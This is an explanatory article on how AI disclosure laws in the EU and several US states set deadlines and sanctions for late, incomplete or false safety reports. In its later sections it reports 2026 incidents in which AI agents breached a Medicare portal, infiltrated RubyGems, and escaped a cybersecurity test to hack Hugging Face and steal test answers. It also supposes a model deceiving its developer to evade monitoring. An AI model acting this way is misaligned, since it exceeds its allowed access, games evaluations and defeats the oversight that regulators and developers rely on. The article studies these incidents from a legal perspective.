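# Sanctions for late or withheld information under AI disclosure laws

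## What AI developers must disclose, to whom and by when

AI disclosure laws require the companies that build the most capable AI models to give safety information to a public authority, the public, or both. The European Union included such duties in its AI Act, adopted in 2024. California and New York enacted their own laws in 2025, and Illinois followed in mid-2026. All these duties exist because developers know more about their own models than outsiders do, and know it earlier. Sanctions for late, incomplete, false or missing information are meant to make developers share what they know while it is still useful. A sanction's effect depends first on what the developer must disclose, to whom, and by when. These requirements are less definite for the results of tests for dangerous abilities than the laws' many deadlines suggest.

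### Dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as helping to make a biological weapon. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), a voluntary EU rulebook for developers, lists methods that include question-and-answer sets, practical tasks, red-teaming (in which testers attack the model as an adversary would), simulations and human uplift studies. In an uplift study, researchers typically give one group the model and another only ordinary resources such as a search engine, set both the same task, and measure how much further the group with the model gets.

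Testers also have to draw out what a model can do, which the field calls elicitation. A model that refuses a question about pathogens may still be able to answer it, since the refusal shows only that its safeguards worked that time. Evaluators therefore prefer to test a version with few or no safeguards, and the Code requires developers to compare the risk with safeguards in place to the risk from the fully elicited model.

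The result is usually a set of scores rather than a yes or no. The developer compares these scores with human performance, with other versions of the model, and with a threshold that it chose in advance. Under the Code, these thresholds are "systemic risk tiers", meaning measurable levels of capability, and a developer must define at least one that the model has not yet reached. Deciding whether a model has reached a tier depends partly on judging how good the testing was, so the Code requires a safety margin in case the tests did not bring out the model's full capabilities. Even with that margin, two honest readers could disagree about a borderline score.

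A regulator has good reason to want the result before release. Until then, the developer can fairly easily delay the launch, add filters, or open the model only to vetted users. After release, people may already be using the dangerous ability, and if the developer has published the model's weights (the numerical parameters that make it work), nobody can recall the copies. Samwald and colleagues count speed and irreversibility among the features that make a risk systemic. Their text also requires signatories to proceed with a model only if its risks are acceptable. A regulator who first sees the evidence after release can review that decision but can no longer influence it.

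### What the AI Act requires and what the Code adds

The EU duties fall on providers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under Article 51 of the EU AI Act, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", as assessed with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks. A model is presumed to have these capabilities once the computing power used to train it passes a set amount. Under Article 52, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after the model meets the condition or after it becomes known that it will.

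Article 55 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act contains the main safety duties. Providers must evaluate their models by state-of-the-art methods, document their adversarial testing, mitigate systemic risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises them. The article does not require providers to send evaluation results to anyone unprompted. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, providers must include the results in technical documentation that they keep up to date and hand over on request. These duties have applied since August 2025. The Commission can enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to the EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

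The more detailed terms are in the Code of Practice. It is voluntary, but the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed it as an adequate way to show compliance with the Act. A provider that does not sign must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI had signed only the safety chapter, and Meta was not on the list.

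A Code deadline therefore has only indirect legal force. Under the Code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act. A signatory that files ten days late has broken a commitment and weakened its chosen proof of compliance, but whether it has breached the Act still seems to depend on the looser wording of Articles 53 and 55. A company that has not signed the Code must satisfy only that wording and any requests from the Commission.

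### Safety frameworks

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, meaning companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It puts heavier duties on "large" frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must publish a safety framework, which explains how it tests for severe risks and what it will do about them. The framework must cover, among other things, the developer's capability thresholds, use of outside testers and handling of incidents. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with reasons, within 30 days.

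New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act adopts much of this text. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the governor signed the original Act in December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as introduced in January 2026, requires large developers to describe "in detail" how they handle the same matters. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect on 1 January 2027, but its framework duty starts a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). In the EU, signatories of the Code give the AI Office an unredacted framework within five business days of approving it internally.

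A framework contains no test results, but it can require a developer to disclose them, because California and New York both require large developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. If a company promised in its framework to tell a government agency whenever a model crossed a biological-weapons threshold, that promise would become an enforceable duty.

### Risk assessments and evaluation results

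The fullest duty to disclose test results applies to the Model Report, in which signatories of the Code give the AI Office a model's risk assessment. The report must include all evaluation results relevant to the systemic risks, along with descriptions of the tests, the scoring, the elicitation and any human baselines. It must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Officials can use the samples to check whether the developer has interpreted its scores fairly, which they could not do from the scores alone.

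The signatory must give the AI Office access to the report by the time it places the model on the market. This can happen before any public launch, because the European Commission's *General FAQ* extends the Act to some models that a company uses internally, if the internal process is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the Union.

The Code lets a signatory delay its full report by up to 15 business days, about three weeks, if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith and the signatory supplies an interim report at once. The interim report must justify treating the risks as acceptable (Measure 7.2) and describe any material changes to the wider risk landscape (Measure 7.5). It may leave out the evaluation results (Measure 7.3), so the AI Office may not see the evidence for the developer's conclusion that the risks are acceptable until about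 three weeks after launch.

A signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's justification, and a later, worse test result could well provide such grounds. The Code allows "a reasonable amount of time" to complete the update, then five business days after the signatory approves it to give the AI Office access. A signatory that deliberately changes a model must update the report before putting the changed version on the market. Signatories must also update reports on their most capable models every six months, with exceptions such as when a model's capabilities, tendencies and available tools have not changed since the last report.

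American states mainly require disclosure through a public transparency report. A large developer in California must publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. New York's bill imposes the same duty in nearly the same words. Illinois requires such summaries in machine-readable form, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm. The Code requires the Model Report to include everything relevant, but California requires only a summary and lets the developer redact whatever it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

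Large developers in California must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from *internal* use of their models. This is the only state duty under which an authority can receive risk findings on a regular schedule without a deployment. The summaries are due every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies in writing. In New York, the summaries go to a new office within the Department of Financial Services, which must agree to any other schedule. Illinois also requires periodic summaries, according to the bill summary on BillTrack50, a legislative tracking service.

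### Reportable incidents

The shortest deadlines all attach to incidents: "serious incidents" in the EU, "critical safety incidents" in the states. Article 55 puts no number on "undue delay". Draft guidance that the European Commission (2025) published in September of that year concerns Article 73, a parallel duty for high-risk AI systems, and the Commission has separately issued a reporting template for systemic-risk models, as MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models* records. The Code gives figures, which run from the moment the signatory becomes aware of its model's involvement:

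- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights;
- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, property or the environment, or for infringements of fundamental rights.

Developers must report an incident if they reasonably suspect that the model led to it. They must then send updates at least every four weeks until it is resolved, and a final report within 60 days of its resolution. They have more time to report a death than a cyberattack, presumably because the drafters considered that disruptions and breaches can still be spreading when the report arrives.

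California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report an incident. New York's bill gives them 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred or learn enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois also uses 72 hours and reasonable belief, and developers must report to both the state's emergency management agency and its attorney general. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, California and New York shorten the deadline to 24 hours, and MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* gives the same figure for Illinois.

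The state definitions of an incident are narrow. In California and New York, the term covers unauthorized access to model weights that results in death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, and loss of control of a model that causes death or injury. It also covers a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, even if no harm results, provided the deception demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The deception must occur "outside of the context of an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". Such deception during a test of something else, such as the model's knowledge of chemistry, would therefore arguably be reportable.

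### Answers to an authority's request

The last kind of duty begins only when an authority asks for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, the Commission may demand a provider's documentation, including evaluation results, and any further information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline, and indicate the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading replies. The Commission's scientific panel of independent experts can also prompt a request. Because the request sets the deadline, the Commission could in principle obtain a test result within days, but it would first have to suspect that there was something to ask for.

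New York's bill has no comparable provision of its own, although other state law may give its authorities investigative powers.

The table sets the duties side by side. The last column concerns a test result as such, with no incident behind it.

| Duty | Recipient | Trigger | Deadline | Reaches a test result? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Art. 52: notice of a systemic-risk model | Commission | Model meets the capability condition, or it becomes known that it will | Without delay; two weeks at most | Only as proof that the model belongs to the class |
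| AI Act, Arts. 53 and 91: documentation and answers | Commission and AI Office; national authorities under Art. 53 | Request | Under Art. 91, the period in the request | Yes |
| AI Act, Art. 55: serious incidents | AI Office; national authorities as appropriate | Serious incident | "Without undue delay" | No |
| Code: safety framework | AI Office | Internal approval | Five business days | No |
| Code: Model Report | AI Office | Placing the model on the market | By that time; up to 15 business days later on conditions | Yes, in full |
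| Code: Model Report update | AI Office | Grounds to believe the risk justification no longer holds | "Reasonable" time, then five business days from approval | Yes |
| Code: serious incidents | AI Office; national authorities as applicable | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | No |
| California: change to framework | Public | Material modification | 30 days | No |
| California, New York, Illinois: transparency report | Public | Deployment of a new or substantially modified model | California and New York: before or at deployment; Illinois: before | In summary |
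| California, New York: internal-use risk summary | Office of Emergency Services; office in the Department of Financial Services | Assessment of risk from internal use | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | In summary, if the test concerns internal use |
| California: critical safety incidents | Office of Emergency Services | Discovery | 15 days | No |
| New York, from 2027: critical safety incidents | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours | No |
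| Illinois: critical safety incidents | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Reasonable belief | 72 hours | No |
| California, New York, Illinois: incidents with imminent danger to life | California and New York: an appropriate authority, such as the police | Discovery of the danger (California, New York) | 24 hours | No |
| Illinois, from 2028: audit report | Public, emergency management agency and attorney general | Receipt of the auditor's report | 30 days | Only if the auditor includes it |

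### A worrying result without an incident

Suppose a developer finds in a March evaluation that its model gives a novice real help towards making a pathogen, and the company plans to release the model in June. Nobody has been harmed, so the finding fits none of the state definitions of an incident. The 24-hour rule does not apply because it covers only incidents that pose an imminent danger. Under the Code, the event is at most a "near miss", a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Near misses have no reporting deadline of their own. A near miss can be one reason to update a Model Report, and data on it may go into the report of a later incident.

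The remaining duties apply at release. In June the company must publish its summary in California and, if it has signed the Code, give the AI Office the full result then or, with the permitted delay, about three weeks later. Between March and June, it must give the AI Office the result only if asked. The Article 52 notice is unlikely to cover the result, because it concerns whether the model belongs to the systemic-risk class, and a bad result on a model the company has already notified does not start a new two-week period. California's quarterly summaries might include the finding if staff were already using the model, but they cover risk from internal use and may not include a test of what outsiders could do with the model.

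If the company shelved the model instead, the release-based duties would never arise. The company could even dispute the duty to answer a request, because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models in research and development that are not yet on the market. Yet an authority might badly want to know about the model's ability, since a rival's model could be months away from having it too.

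State law also does little to require disclosure of test results obtained after a model's release. California requires a transparency report only for a new or substantially modified model. If a developer releases a model in June and runs a better test on the unchanged model in September, the statute requires no new report, though the separate ban on materially false or misleading statements limits what the company can go on claiming. In the EU, signatories of the Code would have to update their Model Report within a reasonable time, while other providers would have to keep their documentation current but disclose it only on request.

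There is a case for giving developers longer to report confirmed test results than incidents, but not for having no deadline. A breach or a death has a date, whereas testers rerun and revise evaluations, and a 72-hour rule for every provisional score would bring regulators a great deal of noise. New York's office will be able to set a longer deadline, because the New York State Legislature's bill lets it consider additional reporting requirements by regulation where they would serve safety and transparency. Illinois requires annual audits, in which, as Skadden explains, an independent auditor must describe whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act and explain each deviation. An auditor who found an unreported test result could disclose it there if leaving it out departed from the Act, but possibly only a year or more after the test.

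## When information counts as late, incomplete, false or withheld

To punish a developer, an authority has to establish that the developer broke a disclosure duty, not merely that it knew something alarming. A developer can break a disclosure duty in four ways. Late disclosure means giving required information after the deadline. An incomplete disclosure arrives on time but lacks something the law requires. A false disclosure misstates the facts or presents true ones in a way that misleads the reader. Withholding means giving none of the required information, or only part of it, so an incomplete disclosure is also a partial withholding. Incomplete disclosure is still a separate category because officials who have a defective document can at least see where to start asking questions.

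The same conduct can move from one category to another. Late information looks the same as withheld information until it arrives. If officials find it themselves first, they may never learn whether the company would have sent it.

### What an authority has to establish

Each breach is built from some or all of five elements: a duty, a trigger, a deadline, materiality and fault.

A company that stays silent about an alarming result commits no breach unless a rule required it to disclose that result. The trigger is the event or state of knowledge that starts the time allowed for disclosure, and the deadline is the trigger date plus that time. Legislators fix the number of hours or days, but the trigger date often depends on what happened inside the company, so most disputes about lateness are about the trigger.

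A materiality requirement excludes trivial errors. California's SB 53 bans only "materially" false or misleading statements and does not define the word. To judge materiality, lawyers commonly ask whether the correct information could have changed a reader's decision. An error in a list of supported languages would rarely meet that test, but misreporting a score above a danger threshold nearly always would, since developers set such thresholds to change decisions. Materiality matters less for lateness, because a report filed two days after its deadline is late whatever it contains.

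A company is at fault if it failed to take reasonable care (negligence) or knew what it was doing (intent). Under many filing duties, a missing report is a breach whatever the reason, and fault affects only how severe the sanction should be.

The standard for completeness varies widely. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy of the statute, provides for incident reports with only four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use. A developer that learns more later "may" file an amended report but need not, so an honest first report could stay sparse without ever becoming legally incomplete. A Model Report, by contrast, is incomplete if it leaves out any relevant evaluation result.

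A Californian developer that redacts a trade secret must describe the character of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as it can without revealing the secret, and must keep the full text for five years. An omission that would otherwise be unlawful may therefore be lawful if the developer discloses and explains it.

### When the time starts

Suppose a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that makes the incident reportable under the state laws. Engineers read the logs on 1 June and have good grounds to believe this has happened. The security team confirms it on 10 June. A committee rules on 30 June that the event meets the statutory definition.

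California requires a report within 15 days of "discovering the critical safety incident" but does not define "discovering". If engineers read the logs on 1 June, the security team confirms the incident on 10 June, and someone decides on 30 June that it qualifies as a critical safety incident, the report could be due on 16 June, 25 June or 15 July, depending on which step counts as discovery.

A deadline that runs from a "determination" resolves the question in the company's favour. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul's memo on signing the original Act described an agreed duty to report within 72 hours of having "made or reached the determination" that an incident had occurred. Under that wording, the report would be due on 3 July, or never if the committee didn't meet. A three-day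 period can therefore end after a fifteen-day one if it starts later.

The enacted text, in the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026), keeps the determination trigger but adds a second, "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief". Under the second trigger, the report would be due on 4 June. The statute joins the two triggers with "or", so a company might argue that it can choose the later one. This argument is weak because the second trigger would then have almost no effect.

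The AI Act's phrase "without undue delay" has no stated starting point. An official has to judge afterwards whether the company had a good enough reason for each day it took. Time spent restoring a hospital's computers would be easier to defend than time spent waiting for a product launch. Wanting legal certainty before filing is also a poor reason because, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has made clear that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

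Another common reason to delay a report is doubt about whether the system caused the harm. The Commission's draft guidance on high-risk systems says an indirect causal link is enough to require a report, according to Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*. For example, a system's wrong medical analysis may cause harm only through a doctor's later decision. The guidance is not binding for general-purpose models, but if the AI Office reasoned the same way about them, a developer could not delay its report until it had ruled out every human cause.

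A company that wants more time can delay its own conclusion by ordering another test, marking the first result "preliminary", or leaving the matter off the committee's agenda until next month. This is hard to police because careful scientists do much of it too. Under a pure determination trigger, the authority has to prove that the company had made up its mind, mostly from records the company wrote, whereas under a reasonable-belief trigger it only has to prove which facts the staff had.

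In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) see the same weakness in the state definitions of an incident. It often takes an investigation to determine whether a model practised deception or showed increased catastrophic risk, but incident reports are supposed to supply the information for that investigation. A company that applies the definition honestly may therefore wait to report until it has answers that only the reporting system could have produced.

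The main duties to disclose evaluation results, by contrast, start at release, so a company cannot postpone them by declining to reach a conclusion. But it can still influence what there is to disclose. California requires summaries of "assessments" and their results, so a developer could call a worrying test a pilot and say that the assessment is unfinished. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to skip a risk assessment or do it badly if a duty depends on the assessment and the law sets no minimum standard for it.

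Early triggers also cause problems. If one engineer's hunch counted as the company's knowledge, authorities would receive many false alarms, and managers might discourage staff from writing their worries down. The New York wording avoids the worst of these problems by requiring facts that support a belief, but it does not specify whose knowledge counts when only one part of a company knows a fact.

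### The Twitter decision

The Irish data regulator faced that problem in 2020. Article 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives a "controller", the company responsible for personal data, 72 hours to notify the regulator after becoming aware of a breach. In this case the controller was an Irish company, Twitter International, and its "processor", which handled the data on its behalf, was the American company Twitter Inc.

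A bug in Twitter's Android app made users' protected posts public when they changed their email address. The regulator's account, the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry Concerning Twitter International Company (‘TIC’)* (2020), sets out how the news travelled:

- 26 December 2018: an outside contractor that handled bug reports for Twitter received one about the fault.
- 29 December: the contractor passed its assessment to Twitter Inc.
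- 2 January 2019: Twitter Inc. began its security review, after a weekend and New Year's Day.
- 3 January: Twitter Inc. judged that the bug might be a personal data breach and decided to start its incident procedure.
- 4 January: staff opened an incident ticket but failed to add the data protection officer to it.
- 7 January: Twitter International learned of the breach.
- 8 January: it notified the regulator.

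Twitter International argued that it had reported on time because it did so one day after finding out. The Data Protection Commission accepted that the company had no actual knowledge before 7 January but still found a breach. It held that Twitter International *ought* to have known by 3 January at the latest, so the 72-hour deadline expired on 6 January. The delay after 3 January came from an ineffective process or from staff who did not follow it. The regulator reasoned that a controller's duty would be less effective if it depended on the processor doing its job. It also rejected the holidays as an excuse for the earlier gap, because Twitter's service and the risk to users continued over the New Year.

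The regulator fined Twitter $500,000, which it put at €450,000, for reporting the breach about two days late. The fine also covered a second infringement, because Twitter's records of the breach did not explain the delay or how the company had assessed the risk to users. The regulator called both infringements negligent. According to Inside Privacy's *Twitter Fine*, the regulator originally proposed a fine of between $150,000 and $300,000, and raised it because the European Data Protection Board, which settles disputes between national regulators, required a reassessment. The inquiry took almost two years.

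Lawyers writing for Inside Privacy call this principle constructive awareness, meaning that the law treats a company as knowing what it would have known if its procedures had worked. AI developers are in much the same position as Twitter International because they hire outside testers, spread evaluation across several teams, and often have a European legal entity that depends on an American parent for information. A European subsidiary that blamed its parent's engineers for not telling it about a bad test result would be making roughly the argument that Twitter International made.

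The regulator chose 3 January because Twitter Inc. had itself identified a potential breach that day. It did not choose 26 December, when the contractor received the report, though the phrase "at the latest" leaves room for an earlier date in another case. If nobody at a company ever wrote down an assessment, a regulator would have no such obvious date to use. The decision concerns data protection, so it does not bind the AI Office or an agency in California, but it shows how an authority can deal with a company that lacked information because it had not made arrangements to get it.

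### California's exception for good faith

SB 53 makes fault part of the breach in one place, its bans on false or misleading statements. A frontier developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own frameworks. Neither ban applies to a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances".

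The exception applies only if the statement was both reasonable and made in good faith. A chief executive who refused to read the test results but sincerely believes a model is safe may have good faith, but is hardly being reasonable. A statement that a well-informed outsider could reasonably have made also loses protection if the speaker knew it was false. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists the exception among amendments that softened the bill, along with one that limited some categories of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm.

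The exception covers only the bans on false and misleading statements. It does not excuse a late incident report or a missing risk summary. A developer that honestly doubts a result may escape liability for saying on launch day that the model was safe, but still be in breach for not publishing a summary of the result.

A commenter on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that a ban on misleading statements encourages companies to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. The objection has some force for interviews and blog posts, which no law requires, and the exception only partly answers it. The objection is much weaker for the disclosures that matter most here, because a large developer must publish its risk summary when it deploys a model and would breach the law by staying silent.

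### The example developer

We will test each sanction on an invented developer. It had a turnover of €20 billion last year, sells its models in the EU and California, and has signed the EU Code of Practice.

On 1 March 2027, a test shows that a company's newest model crosses a biological-risk threshold set in the company's own framework. The company releases the model on 15 March, when its Model Report is due, but doesn't give the AI Office the test result until 14 May, 60 days late. It never asked for the extra 15 business days that the Code can allow, which would have run out in early April anyway.

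These dates fit at least four different stories.

*Honest doubt.* The testers suspect that graders counted half-finished answers as successes. The company files nothing on 15 March because it believes it has nothing reliable to file. The testers repeat the study with new participants, and in early May the second result confirms the first. The company is still late, because a Model Report must include all relevant results and it could have reported the score together with its doubts. It is at most negligent.

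*Delay to protect the launch.* Managers accept the result on 2 March but hold back the report because questions from the AI Office might frighten customers. They send it once the largest contracts are signed. From outside, this looks the same as a delay caused by honest doubt, because in both cases the AI Office has received nothing by 15 March and gets the same report on 14 May. Only emails, minutes and witnesses can show the reason for the delay.

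Suppose the company has run the test five times, and the model crossed the threshold in two of the runs. On 15 March the company reports only the other three. Every figure in the report is accurate, but the disclosure is incomplete. It is also misleading, because a reader would conclude that the model stayed below the threshold in every run. The Code requires samples of inputs and outputs, but these would not reveal the omission if the company drew them only from the runs it reported.

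*Concealment.* The company reports on 15 March that no test crossed the threshold, and a manager has the 1 March run removed from the test log. The company hands over the result in May only because an employee is about to go to the authorities. It intentionally made a false report and intentionally withheld the result.

| Version | What the AI Office receives on 15 March | Breach | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
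| Honest doubt | Nothing | Late | None or negligence |
| Delay to protect the launch | Nothing | Late | Intent |
| Only the favourable runs | A report with three of five runs | Incomplete and misleading | Probably intent |
| Concealment | A report denying the result | False and withheld | Intent |

Officials can notice on the first day a report is overdue that two of the companies have sent nothing, whereas the defective reports from the other two give officials a reason to stop looking. A rule that counted only days overdue would treat all four companies alike, or even favour the two that sent defective reports, because they filed something on time.

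In California, the company that honestly doubted its result would have the best claim to the good-faith exception if it had also told the public that it knew of no serious biological risk. Even that claim is shaky, because the company had a score above its own threshold, which a reasonable company would probably have mentioned.

### Medicare, RubyGems and Hugging Face

The incidents of 2026 were messier. Three of them involved AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, built by OpenAI.

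In June one of these agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reportedly found the intrusion in August, but the government did not hear about it until September, according to Information Age. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable" but described its direct implications as minor.

The notice was late in the ordinary sense, but it was legally late only if OpenAI had a duty to give it sooner. Australia's government has only since announced a law requiring rapid notification, and California's definition of an incident mostly requires injury or very large losses. If California's 15-day deadline had applied, it would have run from the discovery in August rather than the breach in June, and whether OpenAI met it would depend on the exact dates. Under the reasoning in the Twitter decision, the question would instead be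 whether a company running such agents should have noticed the breach in June. If the deadline ran only from actual discovery, a developer with poor monitoring would get more time than one with good monitoring.

The RubyGems case depends on whether an event was serious enough to report. According to The Brussels Times, OpenAI later confirmed that some of its systems had infiltrated RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Ruby Central, which runs the registry, accepted no new sign-ups for four days from 12 May and deleted over 500 malicious files. Independent security researchers revealed OpenAI's role in September and alleged that its agents had looked for ways to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the site for harmless tasks and to gather public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation.

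Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports a Commission spokesperson as saying that the AI Office knew of the incident and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had filed no formal incident report. The article's own opening sentence says that EU rules required such a report, though the article also concedes that the law is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. The detailed statements it attributes to the spokesperson do not include a claim that a report was required. Three days later, Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, nevertheless wrote that Brussels had "admitted" OpenAI's failure to submit a report "required under the AI Act".

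To prove that a missing report was a breach, the Commission would have to show that RubyGems was a "serious incident" and that OpenAI knew enough, early enough, to report it. The disputed attempt to exploit a flaw is relevant to whether the incident was serious. On the second point, it is not clear from the published accounts when OpenAI connected its agents with the events of May. The AI Office's own awareness of the incident would not help OpenAI much, because Article 55 requires the provider to report the incident and describe possible corrective measures.

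OpenAI did inform the AI Office about the breach at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and hacked the platform, apparently to steal the test answers. Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI acknowledged its role on 21 July. Anthropic's models had also broken into three companies during tests, and Commission officials quoted by The Indian Express said both companies had informed them before the incidents became public. So OpenAI's notice came within about five days of Hugging Face's announcement. The Code allows five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when the provider becomes aware that its model was involved. OpenAI was therefore probably on time, unless it knew, or should have known, of its agents' role well before 16 July.

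The American position was less certain. As Arnold and Llerena explain, three of the four categories of critical safety incident require actual harm that this hack did not cause. The fourth, deception of the developer, has elements that are each open to argument:

- The agents got round their restrictions and used stolen answers, but it was unclear whether they tried to hide this from OpenAI or simply used every means available.
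- The hack took place during an evaluation, though one designed to test hacking skill in a closed environment and not to provoke deception. This element was arguably met.
- The incident had to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, since the hack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

A company could thus have withheld information about one of the year's best-known AI incidents and argued plausibly that no state law required it to disclose it. OpenAI gave notice about Hugging Face but not about RubyGems, and Euractiv suggests that the company may read the European duty narrowly too. OpenAI also filed no report when its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised message board.

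The Hugging Face case also shows how a voluntary disclosure differs from a required one. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to a Euronews report relayed in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Constantin's outlet had not verified the report. Voluntary documents may disappoint officials without being legally incomplete, because no rule fixed what they had to contain. A formal request lists what the AI Office wants and sets a deadline, so an answer to it can be late, incomplete or false.

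### Whether the AI Act covers models under test

It is unclear whether the duty applied to these incidents, because several of the agents were running on models still being tested and the AI Act deals mainly with products on the market. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as a central question in the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic.

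The case against coverage starts from the Act's text. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that the Act is "product legislation" organised around ideas such as "placing on the market", and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then. Constantin cites lawyers who rely on the Act's exemption for research. According to *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* in The New Indian Express, four members of the European Parliament, including Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, have argued that current rules do "not apply to the research, testing or development phase". Their concession is more telling because they were complaining about a gap rather than defending the companies.

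The Commission disagrees, but its representatives have described its position in different ways. It told Soares that providers must assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, beginning with its main training run. The New Indian Express quotes the spokesman Thomas Regnier making a narrower claim, that the Commission can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a loss of control affects the EU's internal market. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* was more cautious. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market, as with Hugging Face.

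Only the broad version would cover a dangerous test result obtained in a sealed laboratory, because the other two require an escape or an effect on a market. Those two versions fit the purpose of incident reporting well, since a hacked company suffers the same damage whether or not the attacking model was on sale. Their weakness is that they make the law's coverage depend on whether an accident happens, while the Act's main categories depend on what a provider does with its product.

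The Hugging Face incident may be an easier case than the argument suggests. Arnold and Llerena say the agents were built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a second model, which they call unreleased. This implies that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available. OpenAI would arguably have Article 55 duties for a marketed model even if it misbehaved during an internal test. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Hugging Face incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. An escape involving only unreleased models would make the Commission's position much harder to defend.

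The dispute affects the example developer for just two weeks, because nobody disputes that the Act applies once its model is on the market on 15 March. No provision clearly requires the developer to volunteer the test result before then, so the dispute would matter only if the AI Office asked for the result earlier, for example on 5 March with a one-week deadline. Under the Commission's broad reading, a refusal would be withholding, but under its critics' reading the company could decline to answer until launch day, because it would owe the AI Office nothing for that model before then.

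## Fines for late or withheld information

The EU, California and New York can all fine companies that violate their AI disclosure laws, but they calculate the fines differently. The method matters most to a company that is already late, because each day it can send the information or withhold it longer.

### Four ways to build a fine

A fixed cap sets one maximum fine for the whole breach. Once a company expects to pay that maximum, another week of delay adds nothing to the fine. A fixed cap also hurts a small company far more than a large one.

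When a law caps the fine per violation, the maximum total fine grows only with the number of violations. Another week of delay doesn't raise that maximum if an overdue document counts as one violation however late it is. If each day counts as a new violation, the week adds seven violations.

A maximum fine set as a share of turnover grows with the company, so it can give even a very rich developer a reason not to be late at all. But it does little to ensure that a delay of seventeen days is fined more than one of ten, unless the authority raises the fine for longer breaches.

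Only a daily penalty adds a definite amount for each further week of delay. At €1 million a day, a week costs €7 million, so a company that would gain €5 million from a week's silence is better off reporting. However, authorities usually first order the company to hand over the information by a certain date, and the penalty runs only from then. It doesn't cover the weeks before anyone noticed that something was missing.

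### The acts that Article 101 punishes

In the EU, fines for providers of general-purpose models come from Article 101 of the AI Act. The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 101* lists four punishable acts:

- infringing the relevant provisions of the Act, which include the safety duties in Article 55;
- failing to comply with a request for documents or information under Article 91, or supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
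- failing to comply with a measure requested under Article 93, such as a demand to reduce a risk;
- failing to give the Commission access to a model that it wants to evaluate under Article 92.

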